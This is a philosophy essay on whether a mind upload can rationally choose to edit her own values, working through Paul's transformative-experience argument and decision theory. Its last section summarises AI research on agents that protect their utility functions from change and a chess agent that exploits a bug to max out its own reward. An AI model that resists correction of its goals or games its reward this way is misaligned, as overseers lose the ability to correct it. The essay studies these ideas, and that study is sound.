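# Transformative choice: can an uploaded person rationally decide to change their own values?

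## The choice an uploaded person would face

A transformative choice is a decision to undergo something that will change what the chooser cares about, made without knowing what life will be like afterward. Philosophers have mostly written about ordinary examples, such as having a first child, emigrating, or converting to a religion, where values change as a side effect. A person whose mind ran as software might be able to change her values on purpose, by altering whatever part of the software makes her care about one thing more than another. Could she do so rationally? Should she judge the change by the values she has now, the ones she would end up with, or something else?

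### Uploads and value edits

An upload is a person whose mind runs as a computer emulation of their brain. None exists yet. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) describes one way to create an upload, which is to freeze a brain, record its neurons and their connections slice by slice, and load the record into a program that reproduces how neurons behave. In a more gradual version, tiny devices would learn to mimic individual neurons and then replace them, until none of the original brain was left.

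Emulation is a stricter standard than imitation. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) define an emulation as a model that matches a brain's outputs by running the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. They contrast this with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might copy the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent an answer. An emulation would retrieve the memory, or report that there was none. Lifelike behaviour is weak evidence of emulation. Tuthill and colleagues (2026) showed this in *The digital sphinx* by connecting a worm's wiring map to a virtual fly's body and training a network to translate between them. The virtual fly walked very realistically, even though the system didn't include a fly's nervous system.

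In September 2026, researchers at Google and Janelia, an American research campus, published a wiring map of a male fruit fly's entire central nervous system, the largest brain map so far according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*. By November, a Janelia team had connected fly wiring to a digital body with 96 leg muscles. When they prompted it to walk left or right, its steering neurons behaved much like those of live flies (许, 2026, *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*). Nobody has yet uploaded a fly. A wiring map gives the number of connections between neurons but leaves out much else, including the exact strength and delay of each connection (Mineault, 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*). The largest piece of human brain mapped at this resolution is about a cubic millimetre.

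Philosophers disagree about whether an upload would be conscious. Some hold that consciousness is essentially biological, so an upload would have no inner life. Functionalists hold that the right causal organisation is enough, whether the system is made of silicon or cells. Chalmers leans towards functionalism, largely because of a thought experiment in which a person's neurons are replaced one at a time with artificial ones. If each artificial neuron does exactly what its predecessor did, the person goes on behaving as before. Their consciousness must then either vanish when one particular neuron is replaced, fade away while they insist that nothing has changed, or stay. Chalmers finds it far more plausible that it stays. He assumes that a computer can duplicate what each neuron does, and does not try to prove it.

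From here on, we assume that uploads are conscious. If they weren't, an upload would experience nothing in any of the lives it might choose between, and much of the problem would disappear.

An emulation consists of data and a program that runs on them. In principle, people could copy an upload, store it, go back to an old version or change some of the numbers, as they can with other data. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse brain modelled with simplified neurons would need 15 to 30 kilobytes per neuron, or 1 to 2 terabytes in all, which fits on a home backup drive. At the same rate, the roughly 86 billion neurons of a human brain would fill between one and three petabytes. A faithful emulation might need much more, since nobody yet knows how much biological detail it would have to include.

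Editing an upload is harder than copying one, though, because a technician can copy a file without understanding anything in it. To change what an upload cares about, someone would have to find out which of her connections carry, for example, her fondness for her sister, and then weaken them without damaging her memory of her sister's face. Zanichelli and colleagues count inferring function from structure among the field's unsolved problems. So uploads might exist for a long time before anyone could offer them a reliable value edit, meaning a deliberate, direct change to what an upload wants or cares about. The philosophical question arises only once such edits work, so this section assumes that they do.

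### Utility, credence and expected utility

The usual theory of rational choice is expected utility theory, which Pettigrew (2018) calls "the economists' orthodoxy" in *Choosing for Changing Selves*. A person's utility for an outcome measures how much she values it, and her credence in a claim measures how probable she thinks it is, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). To get the expected utility of an option, she multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by her credence that the option will lead to it, then adds up the results. The rational choice is the option with the highest expected utility.

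Suppose a woman is deciding whether to cycle to work or take the bus. For her, a dry ride has utility 10, a wet ride 2, and the bus 7 whatever the weather. Her credence in rain is 0.3, so cycling has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6, against 7 for the bus, and she should cycle. If a worse forecast raises her credence in rain to 0.5, the expected utility of cycling falls to 6 and she should take the bus.

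The zero and the unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, like those of a thermometer. If we doubled all of this woman's utilities, or added 100 to each, she should still make the same choices. A utility of 7 therefore has meaning only relative to the other numbers on the same scale, which will be a problem when there are two sets of values to compare.

The calculation also assumes that she can assign a utility to each outcome. If she has never been on a bicycle and cannot put a number on either kind of ride, she cannot do the calculation. Switching to another decision rule would not help. Under maximin, for example, she would pick the option whose worst outcome is best, but she would still need to know how bad each option's worst outcome is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* makes this point about decision procedures in general.

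Her utilities also stay the same. Nobody expects riding the bicycle to change what she wants from a journey so much that she would score the whole list differently when she arrived.

### Experiences that teach and experiences that change

Some experiences make expected utility hard to calculate. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience "epistemically transformative" if a person can't assign utilities to its outcomes before having it, and "personally transformative" if it changes the person's utilities.

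A person can learn what an epistemically transformative experience is like only by having it. A first taste of Vegemite is an example. The stakes are low because it leaves the rest of her life as it was.

A personally transformative experience changes a person's core preferences or values, and it can do this even if she learns nothing new from it. For example, an uploaded person might restore a passion for chess that she had at twenty and still remembers vividly. Her priorities would change a great deal, but she would already know what it is like to have them.

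Paul reserves "transformative experience" for experiences that do both. In her best-known example, *Becoming a Vampire* (Paul, 2014), which opens her book on the subject, a person has one chance to become a vampire through a painless, irreversible bite. She would gain immortal strength and new senses, but she would have to avoid sunlight and drink blood, which modern vampires get from cows and chickens. All her friends have become vampires. They tell her that they love it, that their lives have a new purpose, and that they cannot explain it to a mere human.

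The vampires' enthusiasm is less useful to her than it seems. She cannot picture the life they recommend, because she has experienced nothing like it. They also now have the preferences of vampires. They may be right that vampires like being vampires, but it is much less clear that this gives a human a reason to become one.

In Paul's view, becoming a parent is a real choice with the same structure. Before having a first child, a prospective parent does not know what it will be like to be attached to that child. Afterwards, the parent may care most about the child and give sleep, work and old ambitions different priorities. Most people try to decide by imagining themselves as parents. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, Paul (2015) argues that a choice made this way is not rational, whether or not they choose to have a child.

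### Mara's choice

Mara, a hypothetical person, has been an upload for some years. She enjoys mathematics and loves a few friends she has known since school. She can now make a single edit to her values. It would leave her memories alone, but she would care less for her old friends and far more for mathematics. After the edit, she would spend most of her waking hours on proofs and let the friendships fade. In this first version of the case, she gets one attempt and cannot test the edit on a copy or restore a saved version of herself.

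Mara's pre-edit values are what she cares about before the edit. Her post-edit values are what she would care about after it. Each set yields a utility for each of the two lives:

| Judged by | Unedited life | Edited life |
|---|---|---|
| Mara's pre-edit values | 5 | 3 |
| Mara's post-edit values | 1 | 10 |

By her current values, the edited life would be worse than the unedited one, but not disastrous, since she already likes mathematics and would do a lot of it. By the values she would have after the edit, the edited life would be excellent and the unedited one mostly a waste of time.

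Mara can compare the numbers within a row because they belong to one set of values, but nothing so far puts the two rows on the same scale. The 10 in the bottom row therefore does not show that an edited Mara would value her life twice as much as the present Mara, who values hers at 5.

The rows favor different choices whether or not Mara is sure the edit will work. Suppose she has a credence of 0.9 that it will work and 0.1 that it will do nothing and leave her in the unedited life. By her pre-edit values, trying it has an expected utility of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 5 = 3.2, which is less than the 5 she would get by declining. By her post-edit values, trying it has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1, which is far more than the 1 she would get by declining. The same choices come out ahead at any credence above 0 that the edit will work, so better information about the procedure would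 not remove the conflict.

Mara has one advantage over the prospective parent, who can only guess which preferences she will have after having a child. Mara can read the edit's specification to find out what she would care about and roughly how much. But she cannot learn from it what caring that much about mathematics would be like, day after day, or how it would feel to find an old friend slightly dull. The table leaves out this difficulty because its numbers are assumed.

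Mara's choice raises a question of knowledge, which is whether she can know enough about the edited life to put any figure on it. It also raises a question of authority, which is whether she should decide by her present values or her later ones. Pettigrew came to that question while he was trying to decide whether to adopt. The two questions are easy to confuse because the vampire and the parent face both at once, but either can arise alone. If Mara had a perfect preview of the edited life, she might revise her 3. If she didn't, the two rows would still differ, and ignorance could not explain the difference. If the edit instead added a sense for magnetic fields and left everything she cares about unchanged, her earlier and later values would agree, but she still wouldn't know what number to write down.

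The edited Mara might also be a different person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a separate challenge to rational choice: if the change replaces one person with another, the first gains nothing from the second's happiness. Chalmers, writing about uploads who overhaul their own cognitive systems, thinks it reasonable to say that they survive if they change one component at a time and each stage is psychologically continuous with the one before. Mara's edit is far smaller and keeps all her memories, so we can assume that she survives. Whether she has reason to defer to her edited self's opinions is part of the question about authority.

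That question has four possible answers. Mara could judge the edit by her pre-edit values, which she holds when she chooses, and decline it by 5 to 3. She could judge it by her post-edit values, which she would have to live with afterwards, and accept it by 10 to 1. She could treat herself as a collective of present and future selves, as Pettigrew proposes, and take a weighted average of their utilities. The result would then depend on the weights and on how she converts between the two utility scales. Or perhaps neither set of values is enough to decide the question, alone or combined, and she must choose on some other ground or without a deciding reason.

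## Whether an outcome one cannot imagine can be valued in advance

Mara gave the edited life a 3 by her pre-edit values, but she has never lived that life, so it isn't obvious how she arrived at the number. L. A. Paul's best-known argument is that she had no proper way to do so. This question of knowledge arises even if Mara judges everything by what she cares about now.

### Paul's argument

The argument has five premises:

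1. To choose rationally, a person needs a value for each possible outcome.
2. In major personal choices, part of an outcome's value is its subjective value, Paul's term for the value of what it is like to live that outcome.
3. A person finds an outcome's subjective value by imagining herself in it.
4. She can't imagine an outcome if she has never experienced anything of that kind.
5. A transformative outcome is of a kind she has never experienced.

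It follows that she can't find the outcome's subjective value. She therefore can't find its overall value either, or tell which option is best.

The fourth premise relies on a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary, a scientist, has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room and has learned every physical fact about colour. When she steps outside and sees something red, she seems to learn for the first time what red looks like. If knowing all those facts couldn't teach her this, reading about parenthood presumably can't teach anyone what it is like to be a parent.

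The argument applies only to people who decide by what they think the outcome would be like for them. *Transformative Choice* (Paul 2015) states this condition outright. The argument doesn't apply, for example, to someone who wants a child only to inherit the farm. Mara might hope that it doesn't apply to her either, since she can already put a value on proving more theorems and on letting her friends down. Paul replies that the unknown part of the outcome might outweigh the known part. If the edited life felt wonderful or dreadful enough, the theorems and the friends would hardly matter, and Mara can't rule out either possibility.

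Villiger (2024) surveys the debate in *Transformative Experience* and finds three assumptions behind Paul's argument. The first is that decision theory describes people's real mental states and how they reason with them. The second is that people need to know the subjective value of an outcome to make transformative choices rationally. The third is that they have to assess that value by imagining the outcome. Most of Paul's critics reject at least one of these assumptions.

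### Unknown values and missing values

Many economists treat utilities as a summary of a person's choices. If she would choose the edit over no edit, she prefers it, and there is no inner number for her to look up. Paul's argument doesn't apply on that view. It also requires decision theory to assess the reasoning behind a choice, not only the choice itself. Pettigrew illustrates the difference with a man who expects rain and hates getting wet, but takes an umbrella only because he dresses as much like Mary Poppins as he can. He has made the choice with the highest expected utility, but whether he is rational depends on whether the theory also assesses his reasoning.

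According to Villiger, Yoaav Isaacs objected in 2020 that under standard decision theory people choose based on their current preferences and never have to inspect their utilities. On this view, a transformative choice is just a choice with a lot of uncertainty. This is a fair defence of the formal theory, but it doesn't help Mara much. She wants to know what to prefer, and a theory that starts from her preferences can't supply a missing one, though it can check the ones she has for consistency.

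Paul thinks Mara has no utility for the edited life, not just an unknown one. Replying to another critic, Paul argued that a person who cannot represent an outcome to herself has no psychologically real preference about it. Pettigrew is sceptical, because Paul's examples show only that people don't know these utilities. If utility measured how intense a person's pleasure would be, there could be a fact about how much Mara would enjoy the edited life, even though she couldn't yet know it. Paul would have to rule out such accounts of utility, and her examples don't. If the utility is merely unknown, Mara can look for evidence about it.

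### Learning how good something is without learning what it is like

Suppose there is a box, and everyone who looks inside has a good experience that they can't describe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes this case from *Expecting the Unexpected* (Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa, 2015). It seems rational to look in the box, even though the person looking has no idea what she will experience. The third premise would then be false, because she has judged the outcome's value without imagining it. The same can be true of bad outcomes, since nobody has to imagine having a leg amputated without anaesthetic before refusing it.

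Paul replied that someone who looks in the box isn't choosing based on what the experience will be like, whereas prospective parents usually want to do exactly that. She also thinks the chooser has to assign the value herself. In *Reply to Symposiasts*, Paul (2019) conceded much more, writing that expert advice does fill the gap in one sense, because it gives people information about values that they can't get for themselves. Someone could tell a man blind from birth that green will be his favourite colour if he gains sight. He would then know something about how he will value green without knowing what it looks like. This makes it hard to maintain that no value is available in advance. The remaining dispute is whether a person may properly base a decision on a value she learned from others.

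Unlike Mara's edit, looking into the box leaves people's values alone, so when earlier lookers call the experience good, they mean what the next person would mean. Paul's counterexample is the lobotomy. Even if everyone who has had one seems content afterwards, and experts predict that the next patient will be too, that is no reason to have one, because the operation produces the contentment by changing the patient. The box is a good model for an edit that gives Mara a sense for magnetic fields without changing her values. To use edited people's reports about the edit she is considering, she would first have to translate them into the terms of her present values.

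She might not need their reports, because few experiences are completely new. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa argue that an unfamiliar experience's resemblances to familiar ones give partial knowledge of it, often enough to form credences about how desirable it would be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects similar proposals. Someone who has brought up a much younger sibling knows part of what parenthood is like, and graduate students already know what it's like to be short of money and sleep. Amy Kind suggests that a person with a good imagination can scale up from babysitting. Nomy Arpaly attributes the difficulty to simply not thinking of details. For example, few people have considered that coffee would be cold by the time it reached a giraffe's stomach, but they can work that out without becoming giraffes.

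Paul answers that anyone with experience close enough to know what parenthood is like has already had the transformative experience. This protects her claim but narrows it, because whether a choice is transformative now depends on who is making it, and many people facing the standard examples may know enough. Mara has probably had weeks when a proof absorbed her and she forgot to answer her friends, so she knows roughly what that absorption is like. But she has never reached the end of such a week and not minded that she hadn't answered them.

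Pettigrew's reply needs even less. Expected utility theory already tells people how to handle facts they don't know, and he adds one's own utility to the list of such facts. Mara doesn't have to know how much she would value the edited life. She lists the values it might have for her and gives each one a credence. In the table, every value is on the scale of her pre-edit values, where the unedited life is worth 5:

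| Possible value of the edited life | Mara's credence | Value × credence |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (the work is a joy and the losses barely register) | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| 3 (good work, real losses) | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| −2 (a narrow, cold life) | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Expected value | | 3.0 |

The expected value of 3 can therefore be an average over things she doesn't know, and she should decline the edit, since 3 is less than the 5 she assigns to declining. She can also work out how wrong her credences would have to be to change the answer. With credences of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the expected value rises to 5 and the options tie. Her exact credences therefore don't matter much unless she comes to think the best case is about as likely as not.

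Paul's point about swamping holds in a weaker form. Suppose Mara moves a credence of 0.02 from the middle row to a bliss worth 150. The expected value rises to 5.94, and she should accept the edit. If she also moves 0.02 to a misery worth −150, it falls to 2.88. Very unlikely extremes can therefore decide whether she should accept, and the less she knows about a kind of life, the less evidence she has for setting their probabilities. But this is a familiar difficulty with small chances of enormous outcomes, and it also arises when someone buys insurance.

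### Authenticity

Mara's credences would have to come largely from other people, and Paul objects to that. In a passage of her 2014 book that Pettigrew quotes, she says that people who drop the first-person perspective stop owning their decisions and face "a future determined by Big Data or Big Morality". Someone choosing between chocolate and strawberry ice cream remembers both and imagines eating each, whereas someone who consults statistics on parental satisfaction is relying on the experiences of strangers. Pettigrew compares the worry to our unease about a person who settles a moral question by adopting the majority's view.

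He doesn't think the comparison holds, because Mara would consult other people's experience as evidence about her own utilities. A person who defers to the majority on a moral question isn't treating its opinion as evidence of what she herself thinks. Someone who reads reviews before booking a restaurant still makes her own choice. Paul would say that dinner is trivial and that alienation is a risk only in major decisions, but high stakes are usually a reason to want more evidence.

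Paul's argument may also be circular. Khan (2021), in *Rational preference in transformative experiences*, argues that Paul's definition of authenticity undermines her argument. According to Villiger's summary, Khan objects that Paul builds imaginative acquaintance with the outcomes into both rational and authentic preference. If an authentic choice is by definition based on imagining the outcome, then calling a choice based on testimony inauthentic only repeats the third premise.

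Paul does allow an exception, which she calls reflective replacement. When scientists can predict very accurately how good or bad a transformative outcome will be, a person may rely on their prediction and still choose authentically. She can refuse heroin on the evidence that it would make her life worse, without trying to imagine addiction. But it is hard to see why accuracy should make the difference. If she can authentically act on near-certain evidence about other people, she should also be able to act on weaker evidence of the same kind, with a lower credence. Accuracy also can't be enough on its own. If it were, a person could authentically choose a lobotomy because it reliably leaves patients contented.

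In the 2019 replies, Paul redefines authenticity as choosing with the understanding that the choice will change who one is in ways one can't foresee. A person who turns down parenthood even though experts say it would make her happier need not be obtuse or perverse, because she may be choosing to stay who she is. This version is more persuasive, but it no longer depends on any missing value, since Mara could fill in every row of her table, work out the total, and still understand that she is deciding what kind of person to be.

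### Whose experience counts as evidence

Sarah Moss objects to the evidence on different grounds. She argues that credences can count as knowledge and that people should act only on credences that do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains her view with an example about childbirth. Suppose half of all women who give birth call it miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who might decline an epidural doesn't know that her chance is 50%, because she can't rule out belonging to the group with the lower figure. Prospective parents belong to many such groups, and they can't tell which ones matter.

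Pettigrew agrees with much of this. He thinks credences copied from one group's statistics aren't even justified, let alone knowledge, if the person is aware that another group might fit her better. He would include that doubt in the calculation. Suppose Mara had records of many edited uploads, already translated into her terms, and they matched the credences in her table. She suspects that people with lifelong friends do worse. For them, her credences in the same three values would be 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, giving an expected value of 1. If she thinks it equally likely that such people do worse and that they do as well as everyone else, her expected value is 2, halfway between 1 and 3. She has then taken the other group into account without ruling out either possibility.

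Moss could insist that this still isn't knowledge, because Mara may have overlooked a trait that matters. Pettigrew thinks this standard is too strict. Under it, hardly anyone could know, when the stakes were high, that rain was at least 50% likely, because hardly anyone knows all the causes of rain. He also points out that the difficulty isn't unique to transformative experience. A doctor whose treatment cured 98% of trial patients can't be sure that her patient resembles them.

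Suppose Moss is right anyway, and all Mara knows is that the edited life has an expected value somewhere between 1 and 6. Some credences in that range favour the edit and others favour declining. Under a permissive rule, she may choose any option that comes out best on at least one of them, so she may do either. Under a strict rule, she may choose only an option that comes out best on all of them. Neither option does, so the rule permits neither, which is strange because she has to do one or the other. Pettigrew notes that under the permissive rule, Moss's requirement allows the same choices as orthodox theory, which would let Mara adopt any credences her evidence justified.

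### How much the feel of a life matters

Villiger's second assumption was that people need to know subjective value. Krister Bykvist and H. Orri Stefánsson deny this in *Epistemic Transformation and Rational Choice* (2017). They think the problem is serious only for a "texture fetishist", someone who values an outcome mostly for the texture of experiencing it. Other people care about what they achieve, whom they help and whether they keep their promises, and they can assess much of that in advance. Antti Kauppinen goes further, arguing that what a life feels like is irrelevant to such choices. He thinks people should pursue something objectively valuable that builds on their past efforts and fits their commitments.

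Paul rejects the label of fetishism. She agrees that objective values matter, but says they often don't settle the decision, and then people want to know what they would be giving up. A blind man who gains sight may be able to watch films with his children, but he is likely to lose much of his skill at getting around by sound and touch. No moral principle determines which he should prefer. Paul says that if wanting to know what both lives are like is fetishism, then anyone who refuses to ignore human feelings is a fetishist.

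She is right that the interest is normal. Yet a person can care how her life feels without letting that outweigh everything else, and the argument works only if it could. How much it could outweigh varies from person to person. Suppose Mara's 5 and 3 differ only because of her friendships and her work, with the feel of the two lives counted as equal. The edited life would then have to feel better by more than 2 points to change her decision. If she cares so little about how life feels that it could never be worth 2 points, she can decline without knowing how either life would feel, but if it could be worth 20, she needs the table. Villiger, who has defended Paul on swamping, says it is unclear which choices swamping can occur in.

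### Choosing in order to find out

Paul proposes that people can still choose rationally if they decide on the basis of revelatory value, the value of finding out what an experience is like, whether it turns out good or bad. Someone wondering whether to try durian, a fruit that people tend to love or hate, should ask whether she wants to discover how it tastes rather than whether she will enjoy it. Likewise, a prospective parent should ask whether she wants to discover what being a parent is like and who she would become. She can rationally choose parenthood if she does, or refuse it if she would rather keep her present life.

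Few philosophers have accepted this. Villiger collects three objections:

- Paul says that unknown subjective value can swamp the values a person does know. She gives no reason why it couldn't swamp revelatory value as well. Mara might be very curious about the edited life and still find it so bleak that satisfying her curiosity wasn't worth it.
- It is unclear what kind of value this is. If it lies in experiencing something new, then it is itself a subjective value, and she can't know it beforehand. If it lies in something like having a wider range of experience, it is one more non-subjective value, and Paul has argued that those can't settle the matter alone.
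- It doesn't help anyone choose between two transformative options.

The last objection would be especially awkward for an upload, who might have many edits to choose from. An edit towards mathematics and an edit towards music would each be a revelation to Mara. So would an edit that made her care only about counting the tiles in her kitchen, and it might be the most surprising of the three.

Pettigrew adds that rephrasing the choice doesn't change its outcomes, because the only way to discover the taste of durian is to eat some. Paul's proposal amounts to ignoring everything about those outcomes except their novelty, and Pettigrew sees no better case for that than for ignoring everything except their moral or aesthetic value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also raises a concern about the other people involved. Curiosity seems a poor reason for having a child, who will have to live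 with the results.

Revelatory value works better as one consideration among several. Mara may well be curious about the edited life, and satisfying that curiosity is one of the things she values now. If it is worth 1 point to her, the edited life goes from 3 to 4 and she should still decline, but if it is worth more than 2, she should accept.

### Outcomes missing from the list

So far Mara hasn't known which of her listed values the edited life would have. She might also have failed to think of a possible outcome. Decision theorists use the term "awareness growth" for coming to recognise new possible outcomes. Katie Steele and Stefánsson, in work from 2022 that Villiger cites, discuss how to act rationally when one expects awareness growth. Some see Paul's problem as a special case of this. An example is hard to give from Mara's own point of view, because any possibility she can name is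 already on her list.

A person can't include an outcome she has never thought of in her calculations. A cyclist who doesn't know whether it will rain can still assign a credence and a utility to rain, but she can't assign either to hail if she has never heard of it. The most she can do is reserve some credence for "something I haven't thought of", and there is no obvious utility for her to assign to that.

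Pettigrew's method avoids part of this problem because it lists values, not experiences. Whatever the edited life is like, it will fall somewhere on Mara's scale if her present values give it any value at all. Suppose she keeps a credence of 0.1 for the unforeseen and leaves the expected value of everything else at 3. The unforeseen would have to be worth more than 23 for the edit to beat 5, so she can decline without working out what it might be. With a credence of 0.5, it would only have to be worth more than 7, which is less than the best case already in her table. She would then need a much better idea of how unforeseen changes tend to turn out, and the obvious source is the experience of people who have been through them.

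### Values that nobody has held

For some edits there would be no such people. In *On the (Non-)Rationality of Human Enhancement and Transhumanism*, Lyreskog and McKeown (2022) apply Paul's argument to technologies that would raise human abilities far beyond their present range. They argue that a choice is rational only if the chooser considers enough substantial information, and that a transformative experience, by definition, makes that information available only afterwards. They also argue that some enhancements would be transformative, so nobody could rationally choose them. Their candidates include extreme increases in intelligence or moral concern, and merging minds. They also mention mind uploading, which Mara has already been through.

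Lyreskog and McKeown use "rational" narrowly, to mean rational by the chooser's own values. They explain the first premise with a game show. A contestant who wants as much money as possible must choose between an orange box and a purple one. She knows that one contains far more money but has no clue which. Lyreskog and McKeown conclude that it can't be true that she should take one box over the other. They are right, since she has no reason to prefer either. But she isn't irrational whichever she takes, because her expected winnings are the same. How much information is enough depends on the alternatives and, judging by Mara's table, it can be quite modest.

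Their point about data is stronger. Losing a limb may be transformative, but researchers have interviewed many people who have lost one. Nobody has ever had an IQ of 500. Lyreskog and McKeown compare our position to that of humanity before the first spaceflight. Astronauts have since described how seeing the Earth from space changed them, often by giving them a sense of connection with all of humanity. But Buzz Aldrin came back from the Moon without a sense of purpose and struggled with alcoholism for years. They argue that a new astronaut who has read these accounts will still find the experience beyond anything she could have imagined. But she knows much more about how it might affect her than the first crews did.

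An outcome can therefore be new to the chooser or new to everyone, and Mara's edit is new only to her. Other mathematicians have neglected their friends, and some have written memoirs. Suppose instead that the edit would make her care intensely about some property that has never mattered to any human being. The mystery box no longer helps, because nobody has looked inside. Moss's difficulty about choosing the right group does not arise, because every group is empty. Studies of how well people predict their feelings about major life changes don't help either, since those changes had all happened to someone. Mara could still write down three values and three credences, but almost nothing would support the credences unless she could make an edited copy of herself and ask it.

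Some new values would be more familiar than others. Lyreskog and McKeown quote a person with a diagnosis of psychopathy who puts their own emotions between zero and two on a dial where most people's are at seven or eight. If people already differ that much in how strongly they feel, an edit that turned a familiar concern up to twelve would extend a known scale. Mara could look at what happens to people as the setting rises and extrapolate cautiously, but she would have nothing to extrapolate from if the edit added an entirely new kind of concern.

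Lyreskog and McKeown don't think such enhancements should be illegal, since people are free to become parents or fly to the Moon with the same ignorance of what it will be like. Lyreskog and McKeown would prefer that people make these choices with support from others. They also accept that someone who mainly wants to explore new states of mind, or simply to change, could have a reason to go ahead.

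They do think that declining is easier to justify than accepting. A person who declines knows the life she is keeping and how it fits her values, so she has an outcome she can rationally pursue. Paul, who sees no such advantage in remaining childless, has the stronger argument. To rank the familiar life above the unfamiliar one, Mara needs some estimate of both, and she can estimate only the familiar one. To justify declining, she needs another premise, for instance that most changes to what a person cares about will lead her to neglect things she now values. That premise is plausible, and she can believe it without imagining the edited life, but it counts against the edit only if her present values are the right ones to judge it by.

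## Judging the edit by the values held before it

Under expected utility theory as economists normally use it, Mara should decline the edit. The calculation uses the chooser's own utilities at the moment of choice, and Mara now assigns 5 to her present life and 3 to the edited one. The edited Mara would disagree, but her opinion counts only as far as the present Mara cares about it, just as a friend's would.

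Judging the edit by Mara's present values is attractive because the edited Mara will exist only if the present Mara creates her. It would be odd to let the edited Mara decide whether that should happen.

Much of the detailed argument for judging an edit this way comes from work on machines that can rewrite their own software. An upload is in a similar position.

### Why an agent would protect its goals

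*The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that almost every advanced AI system would try to protect its utility function from change. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a talk on the same paper, describes a machine that loves books until an arsonist changes its goal to burning them. It then works against everything it used to want. A machine that can foresee this has a strong reason to keep the arsonist away from its software.

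An agent may resist a new goal even when the goal is harmless. According to *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), an article on Omohundro's website, a chess robot would resist being made to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. Mara's edit is similar. Mathematics is worth caring about, but working on proofs leaves her less time for her friends.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) calls the same idea goal-content integrity. An agent's future self will act on whatever goals it has then, so what the agent wants for the future is more likely to happen if its future self still wants it. The agent therefore has a reason to stop its goals from changing. Bostrom applies this only to final goals, the things an agent wants for their own sake. Agents revise their other goals as they learn. If Mara kept her friends only because they were good at finding mistakes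 in her proofs, she could replace them with a better proof-checker without changing what she ultimately cared about.

In the best-known illustration, as *Preference stability* presents it, someone offers Gandhi, who doesn't want people to be murdered, a pill that will make him want to kill. He knows what the pill does and refuses it because taking it would lead him to murder people, which he regards as bad. Telling him that he would enjoy killing by then wouldn't change his mind.

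Gandhi refuses because he is thinking about the victims, so he doesn't need to be attached to his own personality. Mara might likewise be unsentimental about who she is and still turn down the edit because her friends would lose her.

### What the argument takes for granted

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized Omohundro's argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and found that it holds only for agents that plan in a certain way. At each step, the agent in their model takes an action and chooses whether to keep its utility function or replace it for the next step. Each step yields a utility between 0 and 1. The agent multiplies that utility by a discount factor γ for every step of delay, so its total is at most 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9.

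Whether the agent keeps its goals depends on how it predicts and scores its future:

- A "hedonistic" agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have by then. Everitt and colleagues prove that it will rewrite its goals. They describe a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to set its own utility to 1 whatever happens. With γ at 0.9, it collects the full 10 without winning another game.
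- An "ignorant" agent predicts that it will go on behaving as before, whatever it does to itself. It sees no harm in a ruinous edit, so nothing stops it from making one.
- A "realistic" agent foresees how its edited self would behave, and scores that behaviour by the utility function it has now. Every optimal plan for this agent keeps its goals, except for changes that do no harm by its present standards, such as making its calculations faster.

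The theorem therefore assumes that agents judge by their present values. It shows that such agents will usually protect those values, but it can't show that anyone ought to judge this way.

Gandhi's refusal of the pill seems so clearly right in large part because murder is wrong. A contented murderer who was offered a pill that would make him want to stop killing would refuse it by the same reasoning, because he would expect fewer murders if he took it. His refusal would be just as consistent with his values as Gandhi's, but we wouldn't think it was right.

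The agent must also know what the edit will do. *Preference stability* points out that a less capable agent might want to protect its goals but be unable to tell which changes to itself would protect them. Mara has read the specification, so she is better able than most to predict the edit's effects.

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a 2025 paper by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author, denies that rationality requires agents to preserve their goals. An agent is instrumentally irrational if it fails to take the means to a goal it has. Before it abandons a goal, it may be fully taking the means to that goal. Afterwards it no longer has the goal, so it has no reason to pursue it. The agent therefore doesn't fail at either time to take the means to a goal it has.

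This seems right about goals that fade. If Mara lost interest in her friends over twenty years, she needn't have made a mistake on any particular day. It is less convincing about an edit, which she has to order while she still has her old values. If the edit is certain to work, ordering it has an expected utility of 3 when she could have had 5. Expected utility theory counts that as irrational at the moment she does it, whatever she wants afterwards.

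### Edits that present values would approve

An agent that judges by its present values will still accept some edits. Bostrom lists four kinds of situation in which it might:

- Other agents can see its goals and respond to them. An agent that visibly cares about keeping its promises will be offered better deals.
- Others have preferences about what its goals should be, and it wants to satisfy or frustrate them.
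- It has a goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate.
- Part of its utility function takes up a lot of storage and is unlikely ever to make a difference, so it deletes that part.

Omohundro had already described an example of the first kind, which he credits to Carl Shulman. An agent could give itself a desire for revenge, even revenge that would leave it worse off, and show this desire to anyone who might attack it. He called such exceptions "odd cases", and *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* calls them rare and artificial.

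The theorem leaves them out by assumption. In Everitt and colleagues' model, the agent's utility depends only on what happens in the world, not on which utility function it has. Its edits also don't affect what it observes, so nobody can react to them. This is a reasonable simplification for a chess program but a poor one for Mara, whose friends would notice the change.

Suppose a mathematical institute offers to pay for her friends' computing for the next century if she takes the edit. She might then rate the edited life at 6 by her present values, and she should accept for her friends' sake, even though she would soon care much less about what they had gained. On the forum LessWrong, erratio considers a similar case, in which Gandhi might take the pill because only he can kill a researcher who is about to complete a disastrous AI. If Gandhi cares only about how many people die, he should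 take the pill whenever it would prevent more deaths than it caused. If he also cares about not being a killer, he would need a stronger reason, and perhaps no reason would be strong enough.

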